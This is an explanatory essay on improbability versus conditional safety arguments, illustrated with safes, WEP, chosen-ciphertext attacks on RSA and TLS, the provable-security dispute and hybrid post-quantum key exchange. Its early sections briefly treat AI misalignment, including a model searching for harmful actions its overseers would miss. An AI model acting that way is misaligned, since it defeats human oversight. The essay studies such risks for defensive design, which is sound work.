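# Safeguards that hold even if the worst-case threat is real

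## Two ways to argue that a system is safe

A safety argument gives reasons to believe that a system, such as a reactor or a piece of software, will not lead to unacceptable harm. Most such arguments rest on one of two ideas. Suppose a shop keeps its takings on the premises overnight. The shopkeeper can argue that no burglar will come, because the street is quiet and nobody has ever broken in, or that the safe will hold if one does.

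Both arguments concern a *threat hypothesis*, the claim that a particular danger is real. Here, the threat hypothesis is that someone will try to rob this shop. An *improbability argument* relies on the threat hypothesis being unlikely. A *conditional argument* assumes the threat hypothesis is true and shows that the safeguards still prevent or limit the harm. The two arguments depend on different evidence. A rise in local burglaries weakens the claim that no burglar will come, but it doesn't affect whether the safe will hold. A fault in the lock weakens only the conditional argument.

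The conditional argument doesn't require believing that the threat is real. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on when to assume that things will go badly, describes an imagined cryptographer who concedes that probably no one is eavesdropping but still designs for a constant eavesdropper, because whatever works in that case also works in milder conditions.

Real systems tend to mix the two. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) recounts that the Titanic's hull was divided into sixteen watertight compartments and that the ship could float with four of them flooded. This was a conditional argument that if the hull was breached, the ship would stay afloat as long as no more than four compartments flooded. But people concluded from it that the ship was unsinkable, so it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. The decision about lifeboats rested on an improbability argument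 that the ship would not sink, so there was no need to plan for what would happen if it did. The ship sank in April 1912, and 1,500 people died.

### What each argument bounds

Risk, in the sense of expected harm, is a product of three factors:

*risk = probability that the threat is real × harm if it is × fraction of that harm the safeguards fail to stop*

An improbability argument puts an upper limit on the probability. A conditional argument doesn't try to limit the probability, and can assume it is 1, but puts an upper limit on the fraction that gets past the safeguards. The middle factor isn't specific to either argument. For example, a shopkeeper who takes most of the cash to the bank on Friday has less to lose whatever the burglars do.

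Versions of this formula have been used in practice for years. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, found that several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect against terrorists relied on it, including one that the Department of Homeland Security used. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, applied a similar formula to *misalignment*, meaning an AI model pursuing ends or taking actions that its developer did not intend and would reject. The company factored each risk into the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated.

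In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) calls this an accounting identity, fine "if you could measure these things". That is fair, but an identity still helps to sort claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) matches Anthropic's claims to the three factors. The company argues with some confidence that a severe, undetected misalignment that would show up across many kinds of input is very unlikely. It argues with much less confidence that anyone would contain the harm, so that part of its case is mostly an improbability argument.

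The formula also shows what happens when an estimate is wrong. Suppose the harm is a single disaster of fixed size, so the risk is the chance of that disaster. System A faces a threat with a probability of 1 in a million and has no safeguard. System B faces a threat with a probability of 1 in 100 and has a safeguard that fails 1 time in 10,000. The risk is 1/1,000,000 × 1 for A and 1/100 × 1/10,000 for B. Both equal 1 in a million, so the result alone gives no reason to prefer either system.

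Now suppose that the threat is 1,000 times more likely than estimated. System A's risk rises to 1 in 1,000. System B's threat was estimated at 1 in 100, so it can be at most 100 times more likely, which would make it certain. B's risk would then be 1 in 10,000, the failure rate of its safeguard, and no error in estimating the threat can raise it further.

| What is wrong with the estimates | Risk of System A | Risk of System B |
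|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Threat is 1,000 times likelier (for B: certain) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Threat is certain | certain disaster | 1 in 10,000 |
| Safeguard fails 1,000 times as often | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Safeguard never works | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |

The lower rows show the converse case, where the safeguard estimate is wrong. System A is unaffected because it has no safeguard, but System B's risk is 10,000 times the estimate if its safeguard turns out to be worthless. A conditional argument therefore moves uncertainty from the threat to the safeguard rather than removing it. This is often a good trade, because an engineer can attack a safe in a workshop as many times as the budget allows but cannot watch a quiet street for a million years to measure the threat. However, the workshop tests only cover attacks that the testers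 have thought of.

*Cash, Drugs, and Guns*, a conference talk abstract on InfoconDB, reports that electronic locks from SecuRam, which supplies Liberty Safe and other manufacturers, keep their codes in the keypad on the outside of the door instead of inside the safe. With a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the researchers could open models with a high-security certificate in seconds. 404 Media's *Massively Popular Safe Locks Have Secret Backdoor Codes* reports that Senator Ron Wyden has separately accused two of the biggest makers of such locks of putting little-known reset codes, in effect backdoors, in at least some products. These flaws do not change how many burglars a shopkeeper faces, but they increase the fraction of the harm that the safe fails to stop, and the certificate did not show this.

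Mistakes of this sort can last a long time even when experts are looking. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, discusses a three-message protocol that Needham co-designed in 1978 to let two parties, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob returns her number and one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice then sends Bob's number back, which seems to prove that she is there. Seventeen years later another researcher, Lowe, noticed a flaw. If Alice starts a conversation with a dishonest third party, Charlie, he can re-encrypt her first message for Bob and forward Bob's reply to her. She decrypts it and sends Charlie Bob's number, which he needs to impersonate her. The attack works without breaking the encryption. The fix was to include the parties' names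 in the messages.

### Adversaries and natural hazards

So far the probabilities have been fixed numbers, which is reasonable for an earthquake or a worn-out valve but not for an *adversary*, an agent that chooses its actions to defeat the safeguard.

WEP, an early security standard for Wi-Fi, shows how large the difference can be. The sender attached a four-byte checksum, a number computed from the message, and the receiver discarded any message whose checksum did not match. Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion values, so a message that interference has thoroughly scrambled has roughly one chance in 4.3 billion of being accepted. That is an excellent defence against noise, but Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner showed in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* that an attacker could alter messages and have the receiver accept them. The conference slides *Message Authentication in WEP* explain why.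 The checksum uses no secret key, and it is linear: when a change is combined with a message, the new checksum is the old one combined with the checksum of the change. WEP's encryption flips some of the message's bits according to a secret sequence, so flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the message that the receiver will read. An attacker who knows neither the key nor the original message can therefore choose which bits to flip, work out which bits of the checksum must flip with them, and flip those too.

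Nearly all of the billions of possible alterations would fail, but their rarity gives no protection because the attacker deliberately picks one of the few that succeed. Anderson and Needham compare designing for such an opponent to programming Satan's computer. Unlike Murphy's computer, which merely goes wrong, Satan's gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

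*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* applies the same reasoning to AI models. If a model is looking for a harmful action that its overseers will miss, what matters is whether such an action exists and whether the model can find it. The fraction of possible actions that would be devastating hardly matters, so a small fraction is not a good reason to think things will probably be fine. The essay's author admits to having confused this case with the training process that produces the model. Training does not aim at a dangerous model, so how common dangerous models are does matter there. If half of the models that training might find were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half.

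Unlike an earthquake, an adversary can also react to an estimate of the threat and make it wrong. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, for which the defender may have prepared, and the bottom two, which look too hard. He carries out the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong.

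Secrecy would not fully solve this, because the attacker can learn things that the defender does not know. Brown and Cox illustrate this with two port cities. An attack on the easier target has a 60% chance of success, an attack on the harder one has a 30% chance, and a successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one port, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or split it, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port. In a conventional assessment, the defender assumes that the attacker will take the better odds, so it gives the harder port a zero probability of attack and spends everything on the easier one. But suppose the attacker can find out for certain beforehand whether an attack on the easier port would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case he attacks the harder, undefended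 port instead. Concentrating the defence then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting it saves 576,000. The numbers are only illustrative, but the mistake is a general one. The defender predicted the attacker's choice from its own information, although the attacker could find out more before choosing.

The safeguard's failure rate is no steadier. Brown and Cox point out that a patient attacker waits for a day when success is likely, so the average chance of success is the wrong number to use. Suppose that System B's safeguard is an alarm that is out of order on one day in 10,000. A fire that starts on a random day has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting when the alarm is out of order. A burglar who can tell when the alarm is off, and is willing to wait, can always choose such a day. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier also includes repetition in his description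 of the adversary. Someone with 10,000 independent tries at a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. System B's risk therefore does have a ceiling, but against an adversary that ceiling is 1 in 10,000 only if the figure accounts for the adversary's best attempts, and for as many of them as it can make.

### What a conditional argument assumes

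No safeguard holds against every conceivable attacker, so a conditional argument has to specify which ones it covers. A *threat model* states what an attacker or accident is assumed to be able and unable to do. Rescorla and Korver (2003) describe the usual threat model for internet standards in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*. The attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between two computers and can read, delete, alter or forge anything sent over it, but the computers themselves are not compromised. Rescorla and Korver exclude compromised computers because protecting a conversation in that situation is extraordinarily difficult, and they acknowledge that nearly every security system will fall to an attacker with enough dedication and resources. Spyware on a phone therefore does not refute the argument that encryption protects the call, because that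 argument assumes the phone is not compromised.

For attacks just outside the threat model, designers usually rely on an argument that they are improbable, often without saying so. Borisov and his co-authors warn against this in the case of Wi-Fi. They saw a temptation to dismiss radio interception as impractical because of the special equipment and effort involved, as the mobile phone industry once had. But ordinary wireless cards could already intercept Wi-Fi traffic after a change to their driver settings. Transmitting forged traffic looked harder and would probably require rewriting a card's internal software, but one person could do that and post the result online for everyone else. An estimate that few attackers have some ability can therefore go out of date quickly. Anderson and Needham advise designers to be explicit about their assumptions from the start, which at least lets other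 people see where the improbability argument begins.

When a system has several safeguards, multiplying their failure rates also assumes that they fail independently. Suppose that System B's failure rate of 1 in 10,000 comes from two locks, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If the same flaw causes every failure of both locks, the pair fails 1 time in 100, and System B's risk is a hundred times the estimate. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event or error defeats several safeguards counted as separate. A shopkeeper who puts one safe inside another, both with the same model of SecuRam lock, has roughly this problem. Hansson's example of better practice is the Swedish plan for nuclear waste, which calls for a copper canister surrounded by a layer of bentonite clay, with deep rock around both. If the copper fails for an unforeseen reason, there is some hope that the clay will not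 fail for the same reason.

The *residual risk* is the risk that remains after all the safeguards counted in an argument. For System B, on the original estimates, it is 1 in a million. That figure leaves out anything nobody has counted, such as an attacker outside the threat model, an undiscovered flaw that two locks share, or a mistake in the argument itself. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable boat. The risk analysis gives an extremely low probability of sinking, and lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they would save. Hansson would have the engineer fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong.

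## Encryption that assumes the attacker is already listening

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext that only someone with the right key should be able to decrypt. The threat hypothesis is that somebody is intercepting the ciphertext, and cryptographers assume this even for messages that probably interest nobody except their recipient. Over about a century, they also came to assume that the attacker knows the encryption method, then that the attacker can obtain encryptions of any text they choose, and finally that the attacker can obtain decryptions of almost any ciphertext.

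The first of these concessions came from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published six principles for military ciphers in 1883, when they mainly protected telegrams. The second principle, as Petitcolas translates it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (2023), is that the enemy should be able to steal the system "without causing trouble". Only the key has to stay secret. An army that loses a key can issue another the same day, but an army that loses a secret method has to invent a new one and retrain everybody. Designers do not have to publish their method, but Petitcolas notes on his website that they need to treat it as public while creating it.

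### Perfect secrecy

The mathematician Claude Shannon, who restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system", also worked out how much a key can protect. The standard he set in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) is perfect secrecy: seeing the ciphertext should leave the enemy's beliefs about the message exactly as they were. For every message *m* and every ciphertext *c*,

*P(message is m, given ciphertext c) = P(message is m)*

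The one-time pad meets this standard. The sender and receiver share a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each bit of the message where the pad has a 1. For example, the message might be a single bit, where 1 means "attack" and 0 means "wait". The enemy already thinks an attack is 80% likely, and the pad is a single bit chosen by tossing a fair coin.

| Message | Pad | Ciphertext | Probability |
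|---|---|---|---|
| attack (1) | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| attack (1) | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| wait (0) | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| wait (0) | 1 | 1 | 10% |

If the enemy intercepts a 1, only the first and last rows remain possible. Their probabilities add up to 50%, and "attack" accounts for 40 of those 50 points, which is 80%. A 0 leads to the same answer. Longer messages work the same way, because exactly one pad connects any ciphertext to any message of the same length, and all pads are equally likely. An enemy with unlimited computing power could try every pad, but would only end up with a list of every possible message of that length.

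In Shannon's theory, perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as everything it protects, and the sender can use that key only once. If two messages share a key, combining their ciphertexts cancels the key out and leaves the two messages combined with each other. Perfect secrecy also doesn't prevent tampering. An enemy who flips the ciphertext bit in the example changes "attack" to "wait", or the reverse, without knowing which one the sender wrote, much as an attacker could alter Wi-Fi messages under WEP.

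### The indistinguishability game

Practical encryption reuses short keys, so an enemy with unlimited time could try them all. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, kept Shannon's aim that the enemy should learn nothing about the message, but limited the enemy's computing power. In the journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) proved that extracting any information about the plaintext is hard for such an enemy, however likely each message was beforehand. Cryptographers call this property semantic security. It means that an efficient attacker can guess any fact about a message almost as well without the ciphertext as with it. "Efficient" usually means that the attacker's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length.

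Weaker definitions of security fail in ways that are easy to miss. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) gives two examples. If a definition requires only that nobody can work out the key, a "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged would satisfy it. If it requires only that nobody can recover the whole message, a cipher that encrypts just the second half would pass.

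An equivalent way to state semantic security, and an easier one to work with, is a game between an attacker and a challenger who plays the part of the defender. With chosen plaintexts it goes like this:

1. The challenger generates a random key and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker submits any messages it likes, and the challenger returns their encryptions.
3. The attacker names two messages of the same length, M0 and M1.
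4. The challenger tosses a coin, encrypts M0 or M1 accordingly, and hands over the result.
5. The attacker may request more encryptions, and then guesses which of the two messages it received.

Guessing at random succeeds half the time, so the measure of success is how far the attacker departs from that:

*advantage = | P(the attacker guesses correctly) − 1/2 |*

An attacker who is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.01. A scheme is secure if every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible, meaning so small that no feasible number of attempts would make it useful.

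The game is designed to give the attacker more power than a real eavesdropper, who rarely knows that a message is one of two candidates, let alone gets to pick them. This extra power makes the definition cover partial information. If a program could reliably learn the first letter of an encrypted message, an attacker could pick two messages with different first letters and win every time. Step 3 requires equal lengths because this kind of encryption is not guaranteed to hide a message's length.

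The game also rules out any scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext. The attacker could ask for an encryption of M0 in step 2, compare it with the ciphertext from step 4, and guess correctly every time, for an advantage of 1/2. Encryption therefore has to include fresh randomness, which is why Goldwasser and Micali called theirs probabilistic.

Nobody could test such a scheme against every efficient attacker, so the proof starts from an arbitrary program that wins the game noticeably more often than chance. It shows how to use that program to build another that efficiently solves a mathematical problem, such as finding the factors of a very large number. If no efficient program can solve that problem, then no efficient attacker can win that often, whatever its strategy. The proof therefore depends on a *hardness assumption*, the unproved belief that the problem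 takes too long to solve, and does not guarantee security if that belief is false.

Goldreich thinks a designer can justify assumptions only about an adversary's computing power. An attacker acts after the design is finished and tends to do what the designer did not foresee, so he sees little sense in assuming anything about its strategy. The defender in the game does not have to predict what the attacker will choose, unlike the defender of the two ports.

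### Where probability remains

Conditional arguments in cryptography still contain probabilities, but these come from the defender's random choices. Each guess at a random 128-bit key has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, or about 1 in 340 billion billion billion billion. That chance does not depend on how many attackers there are, what they want or how patient they are. Attackers can make more guesses, but a proper analysis accounts for the number of guesses.

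A security analysis also has to account for the number of targets. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, point out that the classic definitions of security cover a single user, while an attacker may be content to break into any of millions of accounts. If the chance of success against each user is 1 in a billion, and the attacker can try a million users with about the same effort as one, the chance of at least one success is about 1 in 1,000. A company responsible for all those users might not accept that risk, even if each user might accept their own.

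Block ciphers encrypt data in blocks of fixed size, usually 64 or 128 bits. With a given key, a block cipher always turns the same input into the same output, so encrypting each block separately would reveal repeated blocks. A common remedy, cipher block chaining (CBC), combines each block of plaintext with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it. This makes the inputs look random, but two of them can still match by chance. Designers can calculate the probability of a match, but some ignored it.

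The chance is larger than intuition suggests for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday: the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. Among *D* blocks there are about *D*²/2 pairs. If each block can take *N* values, each pair matches with probability 1/*N*, so

*expected collisions ≈ D² / 2N*

*chance of at least one ≈ 1 − e^(−D²/2N)*

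With 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) blocks of 128 bits each, *N* is 2^128 and the expected number of collisions is 2^64/2^129, or 2^−65. The chance of at least one collision is about the same, roughly 1 in 37 billion billion. With the same number of 64-bit blocks, which hold only 32 gigabytes of data, *N* is 2^64, the expected number of collisions is one half, and the chance of at least one is about 39%.

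A collision in CBC leaks information without revealing the key. If two ciphertext blocks are equal, the inputs to the cipher were equal too. Each input was a plaintext block combined with a ciphertext block that the attacker has seen, so the attacker can work out how the two plaintext blocks differ. An attacker who knows one of the plaintext blocks can then read the other.

Cryptographers had known this for many years. According to *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers* (Bhargavan and Leurent, 2016), practitioners often disregarded the attack because it needs some known plaintext and reveals only a few bits in a large stream of data. Nearly 90% of secure websites still supported 3DES, an old cipher with 64-bit blocks, although only 1–2% of connections used it. The conditional argument for these ciphers had always applied only up to a limited amount of data. Beyond that limit,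 users were relying on the improbability argument that nobody would collect so much traffic or that the leaked bits would be worthless.

Bhargavan and Leurent showed otherwise with an attack that they named Sweet32. A malicious script in the victim's browser could not read the secret cookie or password for a website, but it could make the browser send that secret repeatedly. This put step 2 of the game into practice, because the script made the victim's software encrypt the secret alongside text that the attacker had chosen. After about 785 gigabytes of traffic, a collision between a secret block and a known one revealed the secret. This took 19 hours against OpenVPN, a program for private network connections, and 38 hours against a website using 3DES. If all 785 gigabytes use one key, the formula above predicts a few hundred collisions, and the attacker needs only one between a secret block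 and a known one.

The proposed remedies were to disable the old ciphers, or at least to change keys long before the limit. With 64-bit blocks, changing the key every 65,536 blocks, or half a megabyte, cuts the chance of a collision under any one key to around 1 in 4 billion. An ISO standard had been far looser, advising that a cipher with *n*-bit blocks would be safe for up to 2^(*n*/2) blocks, where the chance of a collision reaches 39%.

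### When the attacker can have messages decrypted

A stronger version of the game also lets the attacker submit ciphertexts and see what they decrypt to. In the non-adaptive form, it can do this only before it receives the challenge in step 4. In the adaptive form, it can continue afterwards with any ciphertext except the challenge itself. Shoup's *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security* dates the non-adaptive definition to 1990 and the adaptive one to 1991. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) compared the definitions pair by pair and showed that a scheme can be secure against chosen plaintexts and still fail against chosen ciphertexts.

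Letting an attacker request the decryption of any ciphertext except the challenge is a meaningful test of an encryption scheme. The textbook form of RSA, a widely used public-key method, fails it. Anyone can encrypt a number with RSA by raising it to a public power and keeping the remainder after division by a public number *n*. Real values of *n* have hundreds of digits, but suppose *n* is 33 and the power is 3. The message 4 becomes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31. An attacker who sees 31 multiplies it by 2³ to get 248, which leaves 17. Because 17 is a different ciphertext, the attacker may request its decryption, which is 8, and halve that to recover the message.

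Bleichenbacher (1998) observed in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* that people often considered weaknesses to chosen-ciphertext attacks only theoretical, because the attacks assumed a device that gives the attacker complete decryptions. His attack needed only one bit of information from each query, and ordinary web servers revealed that bit.

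The servers used SSL, the forerunner of the TLS protocol that now protects web traffic. To start a session, the browser chose a random secret, padded it into a standard format, and encrypted it with the server's public RSA key. The format, PKCS #1, always began with the same two bytes. The server decrypted the message and returned an error if the format was wrong. An attacker who had recorded somebody else's encrypted secret could multiply it by known factors, as in the toy example, and send the results to the server. Most produced an error, but when one did not, the attacker learned that the secret times a known factor fell within a narrow range. Later queries could build on earlier answers until only one value for the secret was left.

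Bleichenbacher estimated that this would take about 2^20 queries, or roughly a million, for a 1,024-bit key. His tests against a simulated server, with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, took between 300,000 and 2 million. SSL required strong authentication to complete a connection, but the server sent the error message before that point, so the attacker did not need to complete one. Another cryptographer, Hal Finney, checked three real SSL servers. One verified only the padding format. Another made more checks but sent different errors for different failures, which still leaked the bit, and the third handled everything correctly.

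Better designs already existed. Bleichenbacher recommended schemes that reject any ciphertext whose sender did not know the plaintext, such as OAEP, which version 2 of PKCS #1 adopted. In May 1998, Cramer and Shoup (1998) presented what appeared to be the first practical scheme with a proof of security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack under a standard hardness assumption. TLS, however, kept the old padding and tried to hide the leak. If the decrypted message had the wrong format, the server was to continue with a random secret, so that the connection would fail later, like any other bad connection. Security then depended on every server's programmers making the two kinds of failure look identical.

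Many did not manage it. In 2017 Böck, Somorovsky and Young disclosed that slight variations of the attack still worked. Their 2018 paper, *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, reported that almost a third of the 100 most popular web domains were affected. They demonstrated the attack by signing a message with the private key of facebook.com, and recommended abandoning both the old padding and the practice of sending session secrets under RSA. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped that practice, as *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) recounts, but older software remained in use. In 2023 a researcher at Red Hat found that differences in response time could still reveal the bit, as iTnews reported in *"Marvin" breathes new life into Bleichenbacher's timing oracle attack*.

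For seven years, cryptographers had a definition that would have excluded the padding in SSL. Its critics had judged that no real attacker would ever have the power it assumed, but one bit in an error message was enough to give attackers that power.

### What the game leaves out

The attacker in the game sees only what the challenger hands over. Real equipment also reveals how long a computation takes, how much power it draws, or what traces it leaves in memory. Attacks that use such information are called side-channel attacks. Koblitz and Menezes doubt that any formal model could cover them all. Some theorems promise security as long as an attacker learns no more than, say, half the bits of a key, but nobody can assure a manufacturer that real leaks will stay within that limit. Fixing one leak can also open another. For example, dummy calculations can hide whether a device is processing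 a 0 or a 1, but an attacker who deliberately causes faults can tell which steps are dummies because a fault in a dummy step doesn't change the output.

The challenger also keeps the key and the result of the coin toss secret, so the game does not cover spyware on the defender's device. Rescorla and Korver's threat model also excludes this case.

Attacks on TLS have repeatedly exploited behavior that its security proofs did not cover. According to Koblitz and Menezes, Hugo Krawczyk proved in 2001 that the protocol's way of combining CBC encryption with an authentication code was secure, and assured users that current implementations were safe. His model left out the padding. In 2003 other researchers recovered plaintext by learning whether a server had rejected a message for bad padding or for a bad authentication code. In 2006 TLS 1.1 removed most of the timing difference between the two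 cases, and its designers thought the remainder was too small to exploit. In 2011 another team proved this version secure, but warned that the proof might not apply if servers revealed why a decryption had failed. Two years later AlFardan and Paterson exploited the remaining timing difference, and TLS 1.3 later dropped CBC.

### The dispute over provable security

This history is part of a long argument about what such proofs are worth. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), Koblitz and Menezes argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing and misleading papers. They accept that a proof forces designers to be precise and rules out some categories of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. But they object that readers take "proof" to mean certainty, when a proof can fail at any of four points: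 the description of the protocol, the definition of the attacker, the hardness assumption or the reasoning itself.

Bluetooth is an example of the first. When two devices pair, they exchange points on a mathematical curve, each with an *x* and a *y* coordinate, and the user confirms that both screens show the same six-digit number. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this was secure. Nine years later Biham and Neumann broke the pairing with a simple attack. An attacker between the devices replaced both *y* coordinates with zero, and 25% of the time the devices agreed on a key that the attacker knew. In Lindell's proof, the six-digit number depended on both coordinates of each point, but in the Bluetooth standard it depended only on the *x* coordinates, so the numbers still matched and the user approved the connection.

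Errors in the reasoning were also common. Koblitz and Menezes list ten important security claims with flawed proofs. One of the flawed proofs was the original one for OAEP, the recommended replacement for the padding that Bleichenbacher attacked, and its gap went unnoticed for seven years. Other researchers later supplied a sound proof for OAEP with RSA. In 2001, James Manger attacked implementations of RSA with OAEP through their error messages and timing. Koblitz and Menezes contrast this record with Victor Shoup's confident claim, about two decades earlier, that a proof leaves only a "full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem. Period."

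Goldreich called the criticism "utterly wrong". He mainly replies that most of these failures discredit the definitions, not the practice of proving things. A proof that a scheme meets a poor definition is still correct, and the remedy is a better definition. He also argues that intuition is least reliable against an adversary, because the designer's intuition is useless once the attacker has a different one. Proofs do contain mistakes, but he says schemes based on intuition have failed far more often. He warns against dismissing an attack as contrived, since unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks once looked contrived too.

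The dispute became bitter in 2007, after Koblitz wrote about it in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. On the blog Computational Complexity (2007), Jonathan Katz accused him of name-calling and of belittling an entire field. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007), a reply on Luca Trevisan's blog, links to letters of protest from Goldreich, Katz, Boaz Barak and Krawczyk.

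Bleichenbacher's attack is better evidence for Goldreich, since SSL's designers used padding that did not meet an already published definition. The 2013 attack on TLS favours his critics. The proof was correct and its condition about error reports was stated, but the software did not satisfy that condition, and more careful mathematics would not have changed that. Mathematicians can check whether the conclusion of such a conditional argument follows from its assumptions, but someone therefore also has to check the finished product for places where the assumptions are false.

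Neither side is consistently stricter than the other. Many proofs treat a hash function, which condenses data into a short fingerprint, as a "random oracle" that returns a fresh random value for every new input, though no real function does this. Koblitz and Menezes find the idealisation relatively harmless, since the only schemes known to fail because of it are artificial. Goldreich would rather abolish it, because too many people mistake it for the real thing. Both sides dislike the phrase "provable security". Koblitz and Menezes would replace "proof" with "argument", a word that invites outsiders to question it. Goldreich considers "provable" redundant, because if nobody has established that a scheme is secure, its designers should call its security a conjecture.

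## Hybrid encryption, which stays secure if one mathematical assumption is false

In a security game, the attacker has many powers, but not a fast way to solve the mathematical problem on which the scheme relies. Cryptographers accept the hardness assumption that no fast way exists because capable people have searched for one for years and failed, so it seems very unlikely that there is one. The conditional argument therefore depends on an improbability argument.

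Whether a mathematical problem has a fast solution is a fixed fact, so a "5% chance that this scheme will be broken" measures somebody's uncertainty about what people will discover. No long run of similar cases can check that estimate. The published record is also incomplete, because an intelligence agency that found a fast method would have good reason to keep it secret.

Experts disagree about which assumption is safest. *KEM Combiners* (Giacon, Heuer and Poettering, 2018) compares several. RSA relies on arguably the best-studied problem, and elliptic curves seem to give more security for each bit of key. Learning with errors, a newer problem, is the only one of these thought to resist quantum computers, but cryptographers understand it less well. The paper proposes using several schemes at once, so that encryption stays secure even if the assumption behind one of them is false.

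Quantum computers made the choice urgent. They use quantum physics to do certain calculations exponentially faster than ordinary computers, and a large enough one could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with Shor's algorithm, published in 1994. The US Office of Management and Budget (2026) says in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that, as of June 2026, nobody is known to have such a machine, but one may arrive in the coming decade.

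Post-quantum schemes run on ordinary computers and rest on problems that cryptographers believe are hard for both ordinary and quantum computers. The main one for agreeing on keys is ML-KEM, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It relies on a version of learning with errors, in which the attacker must recover secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. If the equations were exact, school algebra would solve them. *The Hybrid Question* (Ivezic, 2026) dates learning with errors to 2005 and the formalisation of ML-KEM's version to around 2012, compared with 1985 for elliptic-curve cryptography. A designer can choose an older scheme with a known weakness to future quantum computers, a newer one with a shorter track record, or a hybrid that uses both.

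### Combining two key exchanges

A key exchange lets a browser and a server agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper reads everything they send. The older method, Diffie–Hellman, can be shown with small numbers. Both sides start from the number 5 and keep only remainders after division by 23. The browser picks a secret power, 7, and sends the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17. The server picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10. The browser raises 10 to the power 7, the server raises 17 to the power 3, and both get the remainder 14, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper who sees 17 and 10 has to work out one of the secret powers to find the key, which is easy here but seems to be infeasible for an ordinary computer when the numbers are as large as those used in practice. X25519, the version that most browsers use, replaces these numbers with points on an elliptic curve.

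ML-KEM is a key-encapsulation mechanism, or KEM. The browser generates a public key and a private key, and sends the public key to the server. The server uses the public key to produce a random secret and a ciphertext that encrypts it. Only the browser's private key can recover the secret from the ciphertext.

The usual hybrid in TLS runs both methods side by side. The byte counts come from Sardar (2026), *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*.

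1. The browser sends an X25519 value (32 bytes) and an ML-KEM public key (1,184 bytes).
2. The server replies with its own X25519 value (32 bytes) and an ML-KEM ciphertext (1,088 bytes).
3. Both sides compute the X25519 secret and the ML-KEM secret.
4. Both sides join the two secrets and feed them into a function that produces the session's keys.

The last step, combining the two secrets, is easy to get wrong. Giacon and colleagues prove that an obvious method, XORing them bit by bit, is secure against an attacker who only listens but not against one who can request decryptions.

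Suppose one of the two KEMs ignores its ciphertext and returns the same secret whether it receives a 0 or a 1. An attacker can then get the session key even if the other KEM is perfect. The attacker intercepts a pair of ciphertexts, changes the bad KEM's ciphertext from 0 to 1, leaves the other alone, and asks for the session key that belongs to the altered pair. The rules permit this because the altered pair is different from the one under attack. But both secrets are unchanged, so the two pairs have the same session key.

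The remedy is to make the session key depend on the ciphertexts as well as on the secrets. One formula that does this correctly is

*K = F(k₁, c) ⊕ F(k₂, c)*

where *k₁* and *k₂* are the two secrets, *c* is both ciphertexts together, ⊕ is XOR, and *F* is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. If the attacker alters either ciphertext, both terms change unpredictably as long as the attacker doesn't know their keys.

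### The combiner theorem

Giacon and colleagues prove a general result about such combinations. The function that merges the secrets must be *split-key pseudorandom*: its output has to look random if at least one of the secrets is random, even when the attacker chooses all the others. Given such a function, the hybrid is secure against attackers who can request decryptions, provided that at least one of the component KEMs is. For each component *i*,

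*advantage against the hybrid ≤ 2 × (advantage against component i + advantage against the merging function)*

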